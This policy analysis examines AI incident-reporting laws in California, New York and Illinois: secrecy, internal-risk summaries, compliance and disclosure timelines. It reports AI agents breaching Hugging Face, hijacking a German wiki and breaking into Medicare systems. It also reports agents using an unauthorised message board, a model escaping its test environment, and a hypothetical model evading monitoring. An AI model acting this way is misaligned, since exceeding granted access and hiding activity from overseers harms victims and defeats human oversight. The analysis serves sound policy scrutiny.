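California's Legislature justified secrecy in the act on the grounds that publishing a report could endanger people or make an incident harder to deal with, according to the findings that AGORA reproduces. This is a strong reason in the first days after an incident. If a report describes how a model got out of its test environment, publishing it before the developer has fixed the flaw could help an attacker or another model use the same route.

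Developers also want to protect trade secrets, such as details of how they train a model or arrange their computers. Confidentiality may also make them more candid. A company that expects its report to become public will have its lawyers remove every guess about the cause, though an early guess is often what officials need most. Aviation's confidential reports support this argument, but those reports are voluntary and come with protection from penalties, while developers in the three states must report whether or not they feel safe doing so.

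These reasons do not all justify permanent secrecy. Describing a weakness is usually less dangerous once the developer has fixed it, yet the exemptions have no end date. OpenAI published its technical report 37 days after linking its agents to the Hugging Face breach. Companies can evidently explain a serious incident within weeks while withholding some details, although OpenAI chose what to include.

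Secrecy also undermines one purpose of SB 53, whose preamble says that compulsory reporting should give "the government and the public" timely and accurate information. A hospital deciding whether to give an AI agent access to its records gets little help from an anonymous summary a year later. Other developers may repeat a mistake that one company has already reported, a problem GovAI also finds in the EU's system. People outside government also can't judge whether officials acted on reports that only the government can see.

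A better compromise would keep the full report confidential but require a short public notice once the immediate danger has passed, perhaps after 90 days. The notice could explain the failure and the remedy without naming staff or describing defences still in use. A developer with an unresolved weakness could ask for more time. Developers would be somewhat less candid in their reports, but officials could limit this by keeping early guesses about the cause out of the notice.

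### Warnings without an incident

Large developers also have to send confidential summaries of any assessments they make of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally. California has required these summaries since 1 January 2026, and the requirement begins in New York and Illinois on 1 January 2027. The summaries are usually due every three months, even if nothing has gone wrong.

These summaries could give a state its earliest warning. Suppose a developer uses a new model to write most of its code and concludes in April that the model can now avoid the company's monitoring. If nothing has happened yet, the developer has no critical safety incident to report. It would still have to include the assessment in its next summary, which the state should have by July.

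Developers have some control over the timing of their summaries, especially in California, where a large developer can specify "another reasonable schedule" and notify the state in writing. In New York, the office must agree to a different schedule. Yearly summaries would be much less useful for models that change every few months, but to challenge a yearly schedule, California's officials would have to argue that it was unreasonable.

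The duty is to summarise assessments, so a developer that makes none may have nothing to summarise. California partly addresses this by requiring large developers to publish and follow a framework that covers risks from internal use, including the risk of a model evading oversight. Illinois will not require such a framework until 2028. A summary can also omit individual events, since it only has to cover an assessment of catastrophic risk. OpenAI's agents started using their unauthorised message board in May 2026, but a summary sent in June would have mentioned it only if the people assessing risk knew about it and thought it worth including.

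The states treat these summaries as more sensitive than incident reports. California and Illinois restrict access to staff with a specific need to know, and their clauses on passing incident reports to other agencies do not mention the summaries, but New York's office may share them with other government bodies. California officials would therefore have less explicit authority to warn the federal government about an alarming summary than about an incident that had already injured someone.

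### Whether anyone has filed a report

California has required AI developers to report certain incidents since January 2026, but no filed report has become public. This does not show whether developers are complying, because a company that hides a qualifying incident files nothing, as does a company that has none. Nor is it proof of widespread evasion, since the reporting triggers exclude most of the year's known incidents.

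Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the committee chair, doubted at the 10 August hearing that anyone was complying with SB 53. She also said it was "no secret" that no frontier company had met the thresholds for an incident report when the act passed. Companies may have been silent because they had nothing to report, but legislators cannot confirm this.

California's first summary, due on 1 January 2027, could show whether the state has received and reviewed any reports. If there were none, readers will still not know how many events developers examined and decided not to report. The office could ask large developers to disclose that number voluntarily, but SB 53 doesn't require them to record such decisions.

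Employees are the people most likely to reveal that a developer failed to report an incident. California protects staff responsible for managing the risk of critical safety incidents if they have reasonable cause to believe their employer has broken the act and tell the Attorney General. Illinois will protect similar employees. From January 2027, California's Attorney General must produce an annual anonymised summary of the reports employees make to the office. If that summary described complaints about unreported incidents while the Office of Emergency Services reported no incidents, legislators would have a reason to investigate.

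OpenAI has asked California to strengthen its law by requiring developers to monitor models in training and testing for conduct that could get past another organisation's security and compromise its confidential information, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. This would cover breaches like the one at Hugging Face even if they injured nobody. But the proposal, as Engadget quotes it, concerns monitoring. Unless the Legislature also changed the reporting triggers, a developer could find such a breach and still have no duty to tell the state.

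The EU has somewhat more evidence of compliance, in OpenAI's formal report on the hijacked German wiki. The public knows the report exists, but not what it contains.

### How people learned of the incidents of 2026

GovAI lists journalists, researchers, government evaluators, companies and victims among those who revealed the year's incidents. The table compares four disclosures from earlier in the year.

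| Who made it public | What they disclosed | Time since the event | What was still missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| The victim | Hugging Face announced on 16 July that someone had breached its systems | 5 days after the attack began | Whose agents had done it |
| The developer | OpenAI named its models as the source on 21 July | 10 days after the attack began | The warning signs of May and June |
| The developer | Anthropic disclosed three breaches on 30 July | At least 91 days after the earliest test | When Anthropic first knew |
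| The press | Reuters linked OpenAI to the hijacked German website on 4 September | 96 to 126 days after the event in May | When OpenAI first knew |

All four disclosures came sooner than an annual summary normally would have. Four examples are too few to show which source is generally fastest, and they include only incidents that somebody eventually revealed. Victims can disclose quickly because they don't need permission from the attacker's developer, but they have to notice the attack first. Services Australia, for example, did not know about the Medicare break-in until OpenAI told it.

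Company disclosures contain the most detail because the company has the logs, but they are also the easiest for the company to edit to its advantage. Mission Local reports that Anthropic and Meta have also disclosed incidents of unauthorised access since OpenAI's first announcement. Pressure on one company may therefore encourage others to disclose their own incidents. That pressure depends on public attention, which may fade as similar breaches accumulate.

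Government evaluators have less reason than a company to protect its reputation, but they see only the models and tests they can access. They could reveal that a model tends to attack outside systems and still not know that it had already done so during the developer's training. Journalists can expose an incident that a company would rather hide, though they usually need a source, a document or a victim willing to talk.

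None of these sources fully shows what OpenAI knew before the Hugging Face breach, and when, a question Nathan Calvin of the policy group Encode AI raised with Mission Local. A California incident report would not have had to show this either, because the form covers when the incident happened but not when the developer found out. Australians learned more about when OpenAI discovered the Medicare break-in from papers tabled in their parliament.
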